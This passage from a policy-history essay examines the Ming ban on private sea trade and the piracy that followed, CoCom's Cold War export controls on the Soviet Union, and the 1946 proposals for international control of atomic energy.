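After 1529 the Portuguese still could not legally trade with China, and the court admitted very few Japanese. Smugglers supplied both with Chinese goods for the next twenty years, until the court tried to stop the trade by force. The worst piracy of the dynasty followed, and in 1567 the court lifted its general ban on private voyages.

### Silver for silk

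Smuggling became much more profitable after silver was discovered in Japan in the 1530s, because China badly needed the metal. Hongwu's paper money had failed, the state's own mines produced very little, and the government increasingly collected taxes in silver. Zurndorfer cites a 1552 report in which the Ministry of Revenue put the yearly cost of the palace and border defence at nearly six million ounces of silver, more than twice its income. Murakami (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, attributes the growth of piracy to the combination of the ban and this shortage of money while Japan was producing plenty of silver.

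Japanese and European buyers wanted silk in return. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014) cites prices from the 1580s, when about 50 kilograms of raw silk cost 100 liang of silver (about 3.7 kilograms) near the lower Yangzi and sold for 500 liang in the Philippines. Chinese merchants could legally sail to the Philippines by then. The price gap was probably wider under the ban, because merchants risked punishment.

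The Portuguese carried part of this trade. After Chinese fleets drove them from Guangzhou, overseas Chinese merchants urged them to try Fujian and Zhejiang and introduced them to smugglers there. *Boundaries and Beyond* adds that from 1533 some Portuguese got into Guangzhou by travelling with the tribute missions of their Malay allies.

The smugglers met on islands, out of easy reach of officials. The largest market was Shuangyu, near Ningbo, where traders exchanged Japanese silver and weapons for silk, porcelain, fans and pearls. By the 1540s more than 130 Chinese merchant groups were active, some reportedly with thousands of armed men. Lords in Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, let the smugglers store goods and repair ships in their harbours. They also sold people. In 1556 an envoy from Zhejiang found two to three hundred Chinese slaves in Satsuma, whom Japanese families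 had bought about twenty years earlier.

Nakajima notes that Ming records contain plenty of information about the raiders of this period, while evidence of how Fujian's merchants traded with Japan is scarce and scattered. Men who spent most of their lives trading may therefore appear in the records mainly as pirates.

### The families who protected the smugglers

Smugglers needed partners on land. *Boundaries and Beyond* summarises the historian Chang Pin-tsun's account of how the two groups divided the work. Rich families, retired officials, brokers and even serving officials stored and distributed the contraband. Those who went to sea included relatives of powerful families, small traders, vagrants and criminals. They ran the greater risk and were the most likely to turn to piracy if the authorities pursued them.

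Powerful families also financed voyages and protected the crews. When coastguards seized a ship, its backers told the local authorities that the sailors were servants bringing back grain and cloth from another province, and officials released the men and the cargo at once. Some families took revenge by bringing false charges against the coastguards. Many officers who had tried to enforce the law died in jail, and the rest learned to leave such ships alone.

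This protection worked like an informal licence, and a family that provided it might have lost income if the court had legalised the trade. Some of the people with the most influence over enforcement therefore had an interest in keeping the ban in law, as long as it was not enforced against them.

### Zhu Wan's campaign

In 1547 the court put the official Zhu Wan in charge of Zhejiang and of coastal defence there and in Fujian. The coast was already dangerous. In February 1548, while he was inspecting Fujian, about a thousand raiders in a hundred ships attacked Ningbo and Taizhou and burned government offices and homes.

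Zhu Wan forbade anyone to go to sea on pain of death and published the names of influential people who took part in the illegal trade. In June 1548 his fleet attacked Shuangyu at night. His men killed at least 55 smugglers, burned the settlement and blocked the harbour with stones. Kung and Ma report that Ming forces sank more than 1,200 illegal boats in 1548 and 1549. Zhu Wan tolerated some foreign trade, and he received an official Japanese mission in 1548. He wrote that foreign pirates were easier to remove than Chinese ones, and that the hardest to remove were the pirates in caps and gowns, meaning the gentry.

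In March 1549 Zhu Wan's officers captured 206 smugglers at an inlet near the border between Fujian and Guangdong. He feared that the prisoners would bribe their way out, so he executed 96 of them without waiting for the emperor's approval, which the law required. This gave his enemies a strong case against him, and his main supporter at court had already been executed. The emperor dismissed Zhu Wan and ordered an investigation. In January 1550 Zhu Wan killed himself by drinking poison.

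The authorities then dispersed Zhu Wan's fleet and left his post empty for three years. He had broken the law, and a rule against summary executions is a sensible limit on an enforcer, but his opponents used it to end enforcement altogether.

### Wang Zhi and the raids

Several leading smugglers escaped from Shuangyu, including Wang Zhi, a former salt merchant. He ran a large fleet from bases in western Japan, carrying textiles, salt, sulphur and European-made weapons. Kung and Ma repeat a claim that he commanded several hundred ships and more than 100,000 men, which is hard to believe. But he was popular, and Zurndorfer quotes a report that many people offered him their sons and daughters, presumably hoping they would do well in his business.

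The court responded to the disorder with harsher laws. In 1550 it extended the death penalty to officials and civilians who shipped forbidden goods such as weapons, coins and silk. Local authorities also grouped households in tens, and the rule was to execute all ten if one person dealt with smugglers. Kung and Ma found no systematic record of how many people the authorities punished.

Raids increased sharply in the early 1550s. The government called the raiders *wokou*, or Japanese pirates, but according to its own records more than 80% were Chinese. They raided more than two thirds of the coastal prefectures (districts below the level of a province) and occupied a third. Most of the coastal counties of Jiangsu and Zhejiang built walls in response.

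Wang Zhi said the pirates would not come back if the authorities reopened the customs at Zhejiang's ports and let people trade with Japan. He stood to profit from this, so his claim proves little about what his followers would have done. Hu Zongxian, then in charge of coastal defence, persuaded him to return to China by offering the prospect of a pardon. Officials arrested Wang anyway and beheaded him at Hangzhou in January 1560. The raids continued for several more years, and other pirate leaders had little reason to trust a similar offer after his execution.

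### How Kung and Ma tested the link

Kung and Ma tested whether the crackdown had turned merchants into pirates. If it had, they reasoned, attacks should have risen most where merchants had lost the most trade. They used the court's daily records to count the attacks on each of China's 33 coastal prefectures in every year from 1371 to 1640, for a total of 8,910 observations.

The records do not show how much each prefecture traded, so they used silk as a proxy. They classed 11 prefectures as silk centres because the government had set up a bureau there to make silk for the palace and its officials, usually where local people already produced it. They then compared the two groups before 1550, from 1550 to 1567, and afterwards. This method, known as difference-in-differences, takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in the other:

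effect = (change in silk prefectures) − (change in other prefectures)

The result was 1.308, meaning that during the crackdown, yearly attacks rose by about 1.3 more in the average silk prefecture than in the average prefecture without a silk bureau. Kung and Ma describe this as a rise 1.3 times greater in the silk prefectures, which is easy to misread as a ratio.

Before 1550 the whole coast suffered about one attack a year, or 0.03 per prefecture. Suppose this rose to 30 a year, roughly the level Kung and Ma report. A difference of 1.3 would then mean that attacks rose to about 1.8 a year in each silk prefecture and 0.5 in each of the others, so the rise in the silk prefectures would have been nearly four times as large. After 1567 the difference disappeared.

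Kung and Ma repeated the calculation allowing for famine, population density, offshore islands and the number of naval garrisons. They also replaced the court's records with a history of piracy that Chen Maoheng had compiled from other sources in 1934. They tried shorter periods, in case earlier emperors had treated trade differently. In another check, they used whether a prefecture had been a foreign-trade port before the Ming instead of silk.

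| Version of the test | Extra attacks a year, 1550–1567 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.31 |
| Allowing for famine, population, islands and garrisons | 1.29 |
| Chen's records of attacks | 1.49 |
| Only the years 1522–1572 | 1.35 |
| Only the years 1530–1587 | 1.34 |
| Old trading ports instead of silk | 1.41 |
| Silk production predicted from soil | 3.09 |

Silk prefectures were also richer, so pirates might have gone there for gold or grain. The last row addresses this problem. Silkworms eat fresh mulberry leaves, which spoil quickly, so people made silk where mulberry trees grew well, usually on loamy soil. Kung and Ma used the share of loamy land to predict which prefectures produced silk, then tested whether those prefectures suffered more attacks. Because loam is also good for wheat and other crops, they controlled for grain taxes and how well staple crops would grow. The estimate more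 than doubled. The main result barely changed when they accounted for growing European trade or Japan's civil wars.

### What the test leaves uncertain

These checks make it very likely that raiders concentrated on places with goods to sell abroad, but they are weaker evidence about why there were so many raiders. If piracy had increased for some other reason, pirates would still have preferred silk prefectures, because they most wanted to steal silk. The soil test does not solve this problem, since it identifies places where silk was available to both thieves and merchants.

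Kung and Ma treat 1550 to 1567 as the period of strict enforcement, but Zhu Wan, the most determined enforcer, lost his post in 1549, and the government dispersed his fleet. The raids may have increased because he had destroyed the smugglers' markets, because nobody was defending the coast after he fell, or for both reasons. A count of garrisons cannot settle this, because it does not show whether they had enough soldiers or seaworthy ships. Zurndorfer reports that garrison officers often took part in smuggling.

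Enforcement differed between provinces too. In 1554 Wang Bo, an official responsible for the Guangdong coast, agreed to let the Portuguese trade at Guangzhou if they paid a 20% duty and another 500 ounces of silver a year to the holder of his office. He advised them to pose as envoys from Siam so that the court would not interfere. The Portuguese settled at Macao in 1557 and sent a ship to Japan every year to exchange Chinese silk for silver. Historians disagree about who allowed the settlement. *The Viceroy and the Portuguese* (Fujitani, 2022) contrasts Fujita Toyohachi, who thought Guangdong's officials had quietly defied the court, with Dai Yixuan, who argued that the Portuguese had moved in without permission.

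Legal trade cannot account for the whole decline in raids, which peaked in 1555 and were already subsiding by 1567, after years of fighting in which Ming generals defeated many of the pirate bands. It better explains why attacks stayed rare for the rest of the dynasty, since men who could earn a living from lawful voyages had less reason to go back to raiding.

Other evidence supports Kung and Ma's view of the pirates' motives. Many had been merchants, and they seldom attacked their home towns. Xu Fuyuan, a governor of Fujian, observed that pirates became merchants when the market opened and merchants became pirates when it closed. The crackdown probably caused much of the violence, but the figure of 1.3 does not measure how much.

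### The licensed port of 1567

The Jiajing emperor died in January 1567. His successor soon let licensed Chinese merchants sail abroad from Yuegang, a port in Zhangzhou prefecture in Fujian that smugglers had used for decades. They could trade with any country except Japan.

Officials had been asking for a change for years. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* quotes a petition from Tan Lun, a military official. He explained that people on the coast had fish, rice and sugar to sell, and asked how they could survive without piracy if all this trade was forbidden. Many historians therefore think the state gave in to pressure from the coast.

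Lim disagrees in *From Haijin to Kaihai*. She argues that the Jiajing emperor's court had been moving gradually towards limited private trade while it dealt with the pirates, and that it finally accepted the reality on the coast on its own terms. In her view, demands from coastal people mattered less.

The terms of the opening support Lim. A government that had simply surrendered would probably have allowed trade with Japan, which Wang Zhi had wanted and which supplied much of the silver. The court instead chose one port, required licences and kept the Japanese out. The reopening of Guangzhou in 1529 could count as an earlier step in the same direction.

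The laws of 1550 are harder to fit into a gradual relaxation because they made the ban much harsher. The quick change after the emperor's death also suggests that he had been an obstacle, whatever his officials were planning. The two explanations overlap, because men such as Tan Lun both served the court and spoke for the coast. Without the raids, the court would have had much less reason to listen to them.

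### Who gained from the opening

The opening let officials license and tax part of a trade that had been illegal. Licensed merchants no longer had to buy protection from a powerful family, but they now depended on the officials who issued the licences. The court kept the right to decide who could sail and where. By the 1620s, the licensing system had broken down as the dynasty declined.

The remaining part of the ban kept Chinese merchants out of Japan, so the Portuguese could carry silk there and bring silver back with little lawful competition. This gave them a profit similar to a licence rent.

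Fujian's powerful families had other sources of wealth besides smuggling. *Boundaries and Beyond* cites an estimate that they controlled 70% to 80% of the land in Nanjing, a county in the same prefecture as the new port. When the court sent a eunuch to Fujian in 1598 to raise more revenue, influential locals, who already profited from the salt monopoly, saw a chance to profit by working with him. The ban had given such families another source of income, but ending it did not take away their land or connections.

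The ban had been law for 196 years, but officials enforced it strictly for a much shorter time.

| Years | Law | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1371 to the 1430s | Private voyages abroad forbidden | Large coastal garrisons, but repeated orders suggest many breaches |
| 1430s to 1547 | Still forbidden | Widely tolerated, with occasional crackdowns |
| 1547–1549 | Still forbidden | Zhu Wan's campaign |
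| 1550–1567 | Harsher penalties | War against pirates, while Guangdong admitted the Portuguese from 1554 |
| From 1567 | Licensed voyages allowed, except to Japan | Licensing broke down by the 1620s |

In the ban's last century, strict enforcement lasted about two years if only Zhu Wan's campaign is counted, or 17 years by Kung and Ma's dates, though these include the years when the Portuguese were trading at Guangzhou. Enforcement in the early decades is harder to judge, but in the 1380s the government had about 450 naval garrisons and 100,000 soldiers on the coast, so it at least had the means to enforce its orders.

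### The Qing clearance of the coast

The Qing dynasty, which took Beijing in 1644, used a far more drastic method against a stronger enemy, Zheng Chenggong, known in the West as Koxinga. His family had grown rich from trade and piracy, and he was fighting for the fallen Ming from bases in Fujian. In 1661 the Qing began moving people away from the coast, mainly in Fujian, Guangdong and Zhejiang, to keep him from getting food, recruits or goods to sell.

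The distance varied but was commonly 30 to 50 li, about 15 to 25 kilometres. Soldiers destroyed houses and boats, and anyone who went back risked execution. Families lost their farms and fishing grounds at short notice, and many died of hunger or disease, though nobody kept a reliable count.

Under the Ming ban, people could stay in their villages and smuggle. The clearance was much harder to evade, but it did not bring a quick victory. Zheng Chenggong took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662, and his family held it for another 21 years and kept trading with Japan. The clearance may even have helped the family's business by removing competitors. The government began letting some people return to the Guangdong coast in 1669, well before the war ended.

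A Qing fleet defeated the Zheng forces in 1683, and Taiwan surrendered. The dynasty then had no serious rival at sea, but it owed this to the navy at least as much as to the coastal clearance. With the danger gone, the government let people return to the coast and legalised private sea trade. Iwai (2012), in *International Society after 'The Transformation from Civilized to Barbarian'*, connects the change of policy with a new system of regional customs offices, through which the Qing taxed maritime merchants.

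## Denying technology to a rival: Western export controls in the Cold War

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted their own exporters to keep technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Each government's controls depended on the others' cooperation, because the Soviet Union might be able to buy from France or Japan what an American company was barred from selling.

Western governments coordinated their export controls through CoCom, which began work in January 1950. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany and Canada joined within months, and Japan joined in 1953. CoCom had 17 members by 1989.

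### A committee without a treaty

CoCom met in Paris and had no legal powers. It probably never had a written agreement, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members promised to follow rules they had all accepted, and they kept their lists and discussions secret. West German officials told OTA that a formal treaty would probably destroy the organisation, because France would refuse to acknowledge it publicly and parliaments would have to debate the embargo in the open.

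Several European governments had doubts about the controls at the start, but they needed American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states. It never carried out the threat, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

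CoCom had three lists, one each for munitions, nuclear materials, and dual-use industrial goods such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. It divided goods into those members could sell to communist countries only with an exception, those they could sell in limited quantities, and those they could sell if they tracked what the buyer did with them.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask its own government, which could take the request to Paris, where delegates met every week. A single objection could stop a sale. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days but could extend the deadline. They rarely refused, according to OTA's figures.

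| Year | Requests approved | Requests refused | American requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,243 | 12 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,646 | 22 | 0 |
| 1976 | 884 | 36 | 0 |
| 1977 | 836 | 31 | 0 |

The controls were stricter than these figures suggest, because governments had already blocked some sales themselves. Governments also kept awkward cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it approached other governments directly. A member could override an objection by declaring a national interest, but this happened only about 12 times in 30 years.

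### From application to refusal

Computers made up 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977. They were the hardest goods to judge, since a machine that forecast the weather could also help design a missile. In the mid-1970s the American company Control Data wanted to sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, a $13 million advanced computer. The stated purpose was a worldwide weather-forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations. Time reported that the Soviets had been trying to buy the machine for three years.

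Control Data needed a licence from the Commerce Department, which consulted the Defense Department and others. Officials could examine such requests closely. In an earlier case, officials from five agencies prepared a report on a reservation system that IBM hoped to sell to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, sent the report to the Commerce secretary (*Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*, 1975).

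CoCom's normal limit for a computer was a processing data rate of 32, a measure of its speed. IBM's system would start with a machine rated at 14.8 but would eventually have two rated at 43. A booking system needs spare capacity for busy periods, and the officials worried about how the Soviets would use it the rest of the time. The two computers could work separately, so one could take bookings while the other did military calculations.

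The officials considered disabling the type of arithmetic that weapons designers needed most, but found that the change would either cost IBM too much or be easy for the Soviets to reverse. Instead, they proposed supplying 24 disk drives at first rather than 48, limiting the training of Soviet staff, and adding safeguards that they expected to deter or detect any substantial military use. They found no safeguard against the KGB, the Soviet security service. Intourist already passed it information about travellers, and a better booking system would also make it easier to watch people.

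The report left the decision to others. Ellsworth told the Commerce secretary that he had "serious doubts", partly because approval would make it harder to refuse the next large computer.

Control Data offered safeguards for the Cyber 76 too. Its own technicians would look after the machine, and a program would give a warning if anyone tried to change the machine's task. But the Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, break codes and track Soviet submarines, and scientists at the Defense Department were alarmed. Costick (1977), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that such technology was vital to weapons and intelligence, and 309 members of Congress asked President Carter to stop the sale. Carter had favoured it at first but changed his mind. The Commerce Department refused the licence, so the other members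 of CoCom did not vote on the sale.

### Who could stop a sale

Within CoCom, the power to refuse belonged mostly to the United States, which objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. The other members turned down no American requests in the four years for which OTA gives figures. American officials had usually screened their own companies' requests more strictly than the allies would have, so this was not necessarily favouritism, but a French or German exporter could reasonably feel that the veto was used only against the allies' requests.

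The United States also claimed control over its technology after selling it. A French company that had bought a licensed American machine needed Washington's permission to resell it, as an American company would. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that no other CoCom member imposed such re-export controls. These controls gave American officials a power over foreign companies that CoCom had never voted to give them.

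Many Europeans suspected a commercial motive. The historians Krige and Daniels quote a 1984 memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of "technological imperialism" and suggested that the Americans were using national security to protect their companies' lead. French officials told OTA that a country without a product would block another country's sale until it had developed its own. When the Americans took months to answer a request, exporters elsewhere thought the Americans were stalling their competitors. Some of the delay was not deliberate, since auditors found in 1979 that some American export officials did not know CoCom had deadlines.

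In Washington, State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury also had to agree with one another. Any of them could hold up a sale, because a disagreement could pass through three levels of committee. They could also give way under pressure. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, reports that the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which likely helped them improve their missile guidance. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes what seems to be the same case, in which Commerce had earlier refused the licences but approved them after Defense dropped its objection. Nobody had yet settled whether the Swiss could be persuaded not to sell the Soviets similar machines.

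Allied governments had a different kind of power, because only they could enforce CoCom's rules on most of their companies. A government that disliked a rule could interpret it loosely or fail to check that companies followed it. American businessmen often complained about a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland that their own government would never have allowed. Any ally could also keep a new item off the list, because additions required unanimous agreement.

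American influence over the allies' exports was probably greatest in CoCom's first years. It declined as aid ended and as Europe and Japan developed their own advanced technology. The veto may have helped the United States keep some of the influence it already had in 1949, but little evidence suggests that running the regime increased that influence.

### The pipelines of 1962 and 1982

Two disputes over Soviet pipelines show this decline. In 1962 the United States tried to delay an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe by stopping exports of wide steel pipe. It acted through NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. The West German government made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. OTA reports that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

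Twenty years later, West Germany refused as well. European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration disliked the project, and after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, it imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In 1982 it extended them to foreign companies, which required British, French and West German firms to break contracts that their governments supported.

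Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." British workers were losing their jobs over the sanctions while American farmers continued to sell wheat to the Soviet Union. The French foreign minister accused the United States of economic warfare against its allies. European governments told their companies to ignore the American orders and deliver the equipment, and the United States eventually backed down.

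The United States could seriously harm a single foreign company by cutting it off from American technology, but it could not easily do this to leading companies from all its main allies at once without damaging the alliance the controls were supposed to protect. The allies had joined CoCom to withhold military technology, and they did not accept that membership allowed Washington to use their trade to punish Soviet conduct in Poland.

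### Why the lists grew

Lind and Mastanduno argue that export controls tend to spread from a few military goods to much of the economy. The number of items on CoCom's list does not follow this pattern. OTA counts 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 during the Korean War, 118 in July 1958 and 149 in March 1976. But one item may be a single machine or a whole class of equipment, so the count is a crude measure. The figures also end just as the United States was beginning a new push for broader controls.

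That push owed much to a Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments. In its 1976 report, the task force argued that the technology most worth protecting was the knowledge of how to design and make a product. A country that learns to build computers can make as many as it likes, instead of having only the ones it buys.

Controls on finished goods continued, although this could have been a reason to relax them, and the Defense Department drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas, including software and sensors. Even the task force wanted to restrict computers for civilian use, because people who worked with them would become better at developing advanced technology. The allies were reluctant to follow. Some of their officials told OTA that they had no legal power over know-how and could not separate it from products.

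Presidents also used licences to reward or punish Soviet behaviour. Lind and Mastanduno list the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland among the events that led to new restrictions. Exporters called this "light switch" diplomacy and said it made contracts hard to plan. In July 1978, Carter refused Sperry-Univac a licence for a computer for the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French company got the contract.

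Congress gave officials another reason to be strict. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some traveled in trucks from the Kama River plant, which the Soviets had equipped with Western machinery. Politicians were outraged that officials had approved the machinery. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers even though, as *The Economist* pointed out, anyone could buy one in a thousand places.

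### How restricted technology reached the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union got some Western technology by buying it legally, reading journals and sending scientists to conferences. It also stole technology on a large scale. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and technology. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were working on this, including some 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. They bribed customs officials and bought goods through dummy companies. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75% of their militarily significant Western technology through their intelligence services, which also collected information openly.

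The most notorious leak was a commercial sale that began in 1981, when a Soviet importer approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for computer-controlled machines that could shape large submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, helped set up the machines (Bown 2023, *The Return of Export Controls*). According to Galeev and Sastry, the equipment got past officials because Norway's trade ministry listed it as spare parts for a civilian plant and Japan's recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

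The machines ended up at a shipyard in Leningrad, and Soviet submarines became much quieter. After the sale became public in 1987, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Japanese courts fined the company $15,000, less than a thousandth of the $17 million price that Merton gives for the machines in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Bown cites an estimate that the United States would need to spend $8 billion on new ways to track submarines. A higher figure of $30 billion rested mainly on the claim, which Merton calls hyperbolic, that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet.

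Investigators also found that Kongsberg had been working with French, German, Italian and British toolmakers on potentially dangerous sales since the early 1970s. In 1988 Congress passed a law that let the American government ban imports from foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules and sue them for damages. Bown warns that allies could be less willing to add a product to the list if their companies faced harsher penalties for selling it.

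### Whether the controls slowed the Soviet Union

American officials often judged the controls by how far the Soviet Union was behind, but estimates of the gap varied widely.

| Source of estimate | Field | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Western experts cited by Time, about 1977 | Computers | 3–10 years |
| Maurice Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
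| Defense Department, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductors | 8–9 years |

Some of these people had a stake in the answer. Mountain directed the Defense Department's export controls and thought they had helped create the lead he described. The department based its own figures on documents from a Soviet source, code-named Farewell, inside Directorate T, and used them to show how much the Soviets had gained by acquiring Western technology.

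Even a precise measure of the gap would not show what the controls achieved, because nobody could observe how large the gap would have been without them. If Soviet chips were eight years behind and would otherwise have been six years behind, the controls gained the United States two years. The CIA's 1986 report described controls as only "possibly" a cause of the gap and attributed it more to poor Soviet production and management. Philip Hanson, who wrote a detailed study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed progress.

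Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, and that the technology gap did not close. This comparison is weak evidence, because new equipment can take years to make a difference and much else changed in that decade. Defense Department figures also show the gap shrinking by about half soon afterwards. The paper also reports that studies designed to find an effect of controls had not found substantial evidence of one.

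There is stronger evidence that the Soviet Union made poor use of the technology it did obtain. Installing new equipment could make managers miss their production quotas. Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, although Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers years earlier. At one chemical plant, managers asked British suppliers to replace the instruction "open valve A" with one telling workers to use both hands and how many turns to make. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip and built a factory for it, Western companies had moved on to better ones.

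Western export controls may have caused some of the difficulty the Soviets had in using the technology they obtained. A legal buyer can get training, spare parts and repairs from the manufacturer, while someone with a smuggled machine usually cannot. Levin and colleagues note that the Soviets often obtained finished products without what they needed to operate, maintain or develop them. So the controls could have mattered even if the Soviets could not use much of what they already had.

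The best case for CoCom also relies on what Soviet leaders did. They lobbied hard against the controls and assigned hundreds of agents to get around them, which they would hardly have done if the controls were only a nuisance. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) argues that changes in Western controls led to corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked, despite its leaks. In *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, Leese (2023) sees the computer embargo as part of a successful US strategy of using computerised weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers.

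Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful. They consider CoCom a clear failure if the aim was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. They accept that it plausibly helped the West stay ahead in military technology but think the Soviet economic system mattered more. The evidence seems too weak to credit CoCom with much of the Soviet Union's general backwardness, but it is stronger for some specific items. The propellers the Soviets made after the Toshiba sale were more advanced than any they had made before, which suggests that withholding the machines had worked until then.

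### What the controls cost and whether citizens lost freedom

A 1987 National Academy of Sciences study is usually quoted as estimating that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The dollar figure was about 0.2% of national output and exceeded the United States' entire trade with communist countries in 1978, which the Office of Technology Assessment put at $6.3 billion. Lost sales to the Soviet bloc can hardly account for all of it, so much of the cost must have come from elsewhere, such as paperwork and lost sales to Western customers who bought from other suppliers to avoid American re-export rules.

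The figures are also uncertain, since some customers might have chosen a European or Japanese product even without the controls, and many of the workers counted in the jobs figure would have found other work. OTA had concluded in 1979 that controls were not a serious barrier to American trade with the East as a whole. The larger obstacle was that communist countries had too little Western currency, because they exported few goods that Western customers wanted.

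The controls also hurt countries that were trying to become less dependent on Moscow. Phenomenal World (2021) describes how Romania set up a joint venture with Control Data, hoping to eventually buy a powerful computer for oil exploration. Romania wanted the computer partly to gain more autonomy from the Soviet Union, but neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department would support the sale.

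CoCom did little to limit the freedom of most people in its member states, since they could still use the technology their governments withheld from the Soviet Union. The members that were democracies in 1950 were still democracies when CoCom ended. Portugal joined as a dictatorship and became a democracy in the 1970s, though CoCom had no obvious part in that.

Export controls limited whom exporters could sell to and threatened to limit how freely scientists could share their work. Once the United States began to control know-how, a lecture or a visit from a foreign researcher could count as a transfer of technology. Krige and Daniels recall that this led to debates in the early 1980s about academic freedom and the First Amendment right to free speech. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US government also cut back scientific exchanges with it.

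Secrecy reduced public control over the policy. Voters in many member countries heard little about CoCom, and their parliaments did not have to approve its decisions. There was much more public debate in the United States, where Congress often demanded stricter controls.

### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its main target when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and its members disbanded it in 1994. The United States gave up its veto over allied sales without resisting, but it kept its own export laws, including its claimed right to control re-exports.

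In 1996 the former CoCom members and other countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It now has 42 participants, including Russia. They maintain a common control list and exchange information about exports, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and no other participant can veto it. The arrangement does not name any country as a target.

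Changes to the list still require every member's consent, so Russia can block them. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates and used the shared information for intelligence. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China mostly outside the arrangement, through its own laws and separate talks with allies.

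## Allowing some states and forbidding others: nuclear weapons

CoCom's controls on nuclear materials covered only sales to communist countries. Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading anywhere began in 1946, when only the United States had them. Governments first discussed giving the dangerous part of the nuclear industry to an international body. When that failed, they eventually settled for a treaty that lets five states keep their weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that proposals for an international AI monopoly modelled on the 1946 plans face some of the same obstacles.

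### An international owner

To make a bomb, a country needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a fast chain reaction. It can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the rare form that splits most easily, or make plutonium in a reactor. Civilian programs use much the same plants, so a country could run them openly for years and then switch to making bombs.

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department asked five consultants how to prevent this. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The history *The Manhattan Project* credits Oppenheimer with most of the resulting plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

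*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains why its consultants, who began by looking for a good system of inspection, gave up on inspection alone. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. Few able people would want such dreary work, and inspectors could easily miss a method they had never heard of. Countries would also suspect each other of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat first.

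The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous activities. Carnegie Endowment (2005) lists uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment among them. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any nationally controlled enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

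The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those in its own territory. A country that did seize them would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, and the others could use that time to prepare.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan*, he asked for swift punishment of violators and insisted that no country be able to veto it. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge and to have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Control over both a weapon and a source of electricity would have made the Authority a very powerful enforcer, although neither plan gave it an army.

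### Who would disarm first

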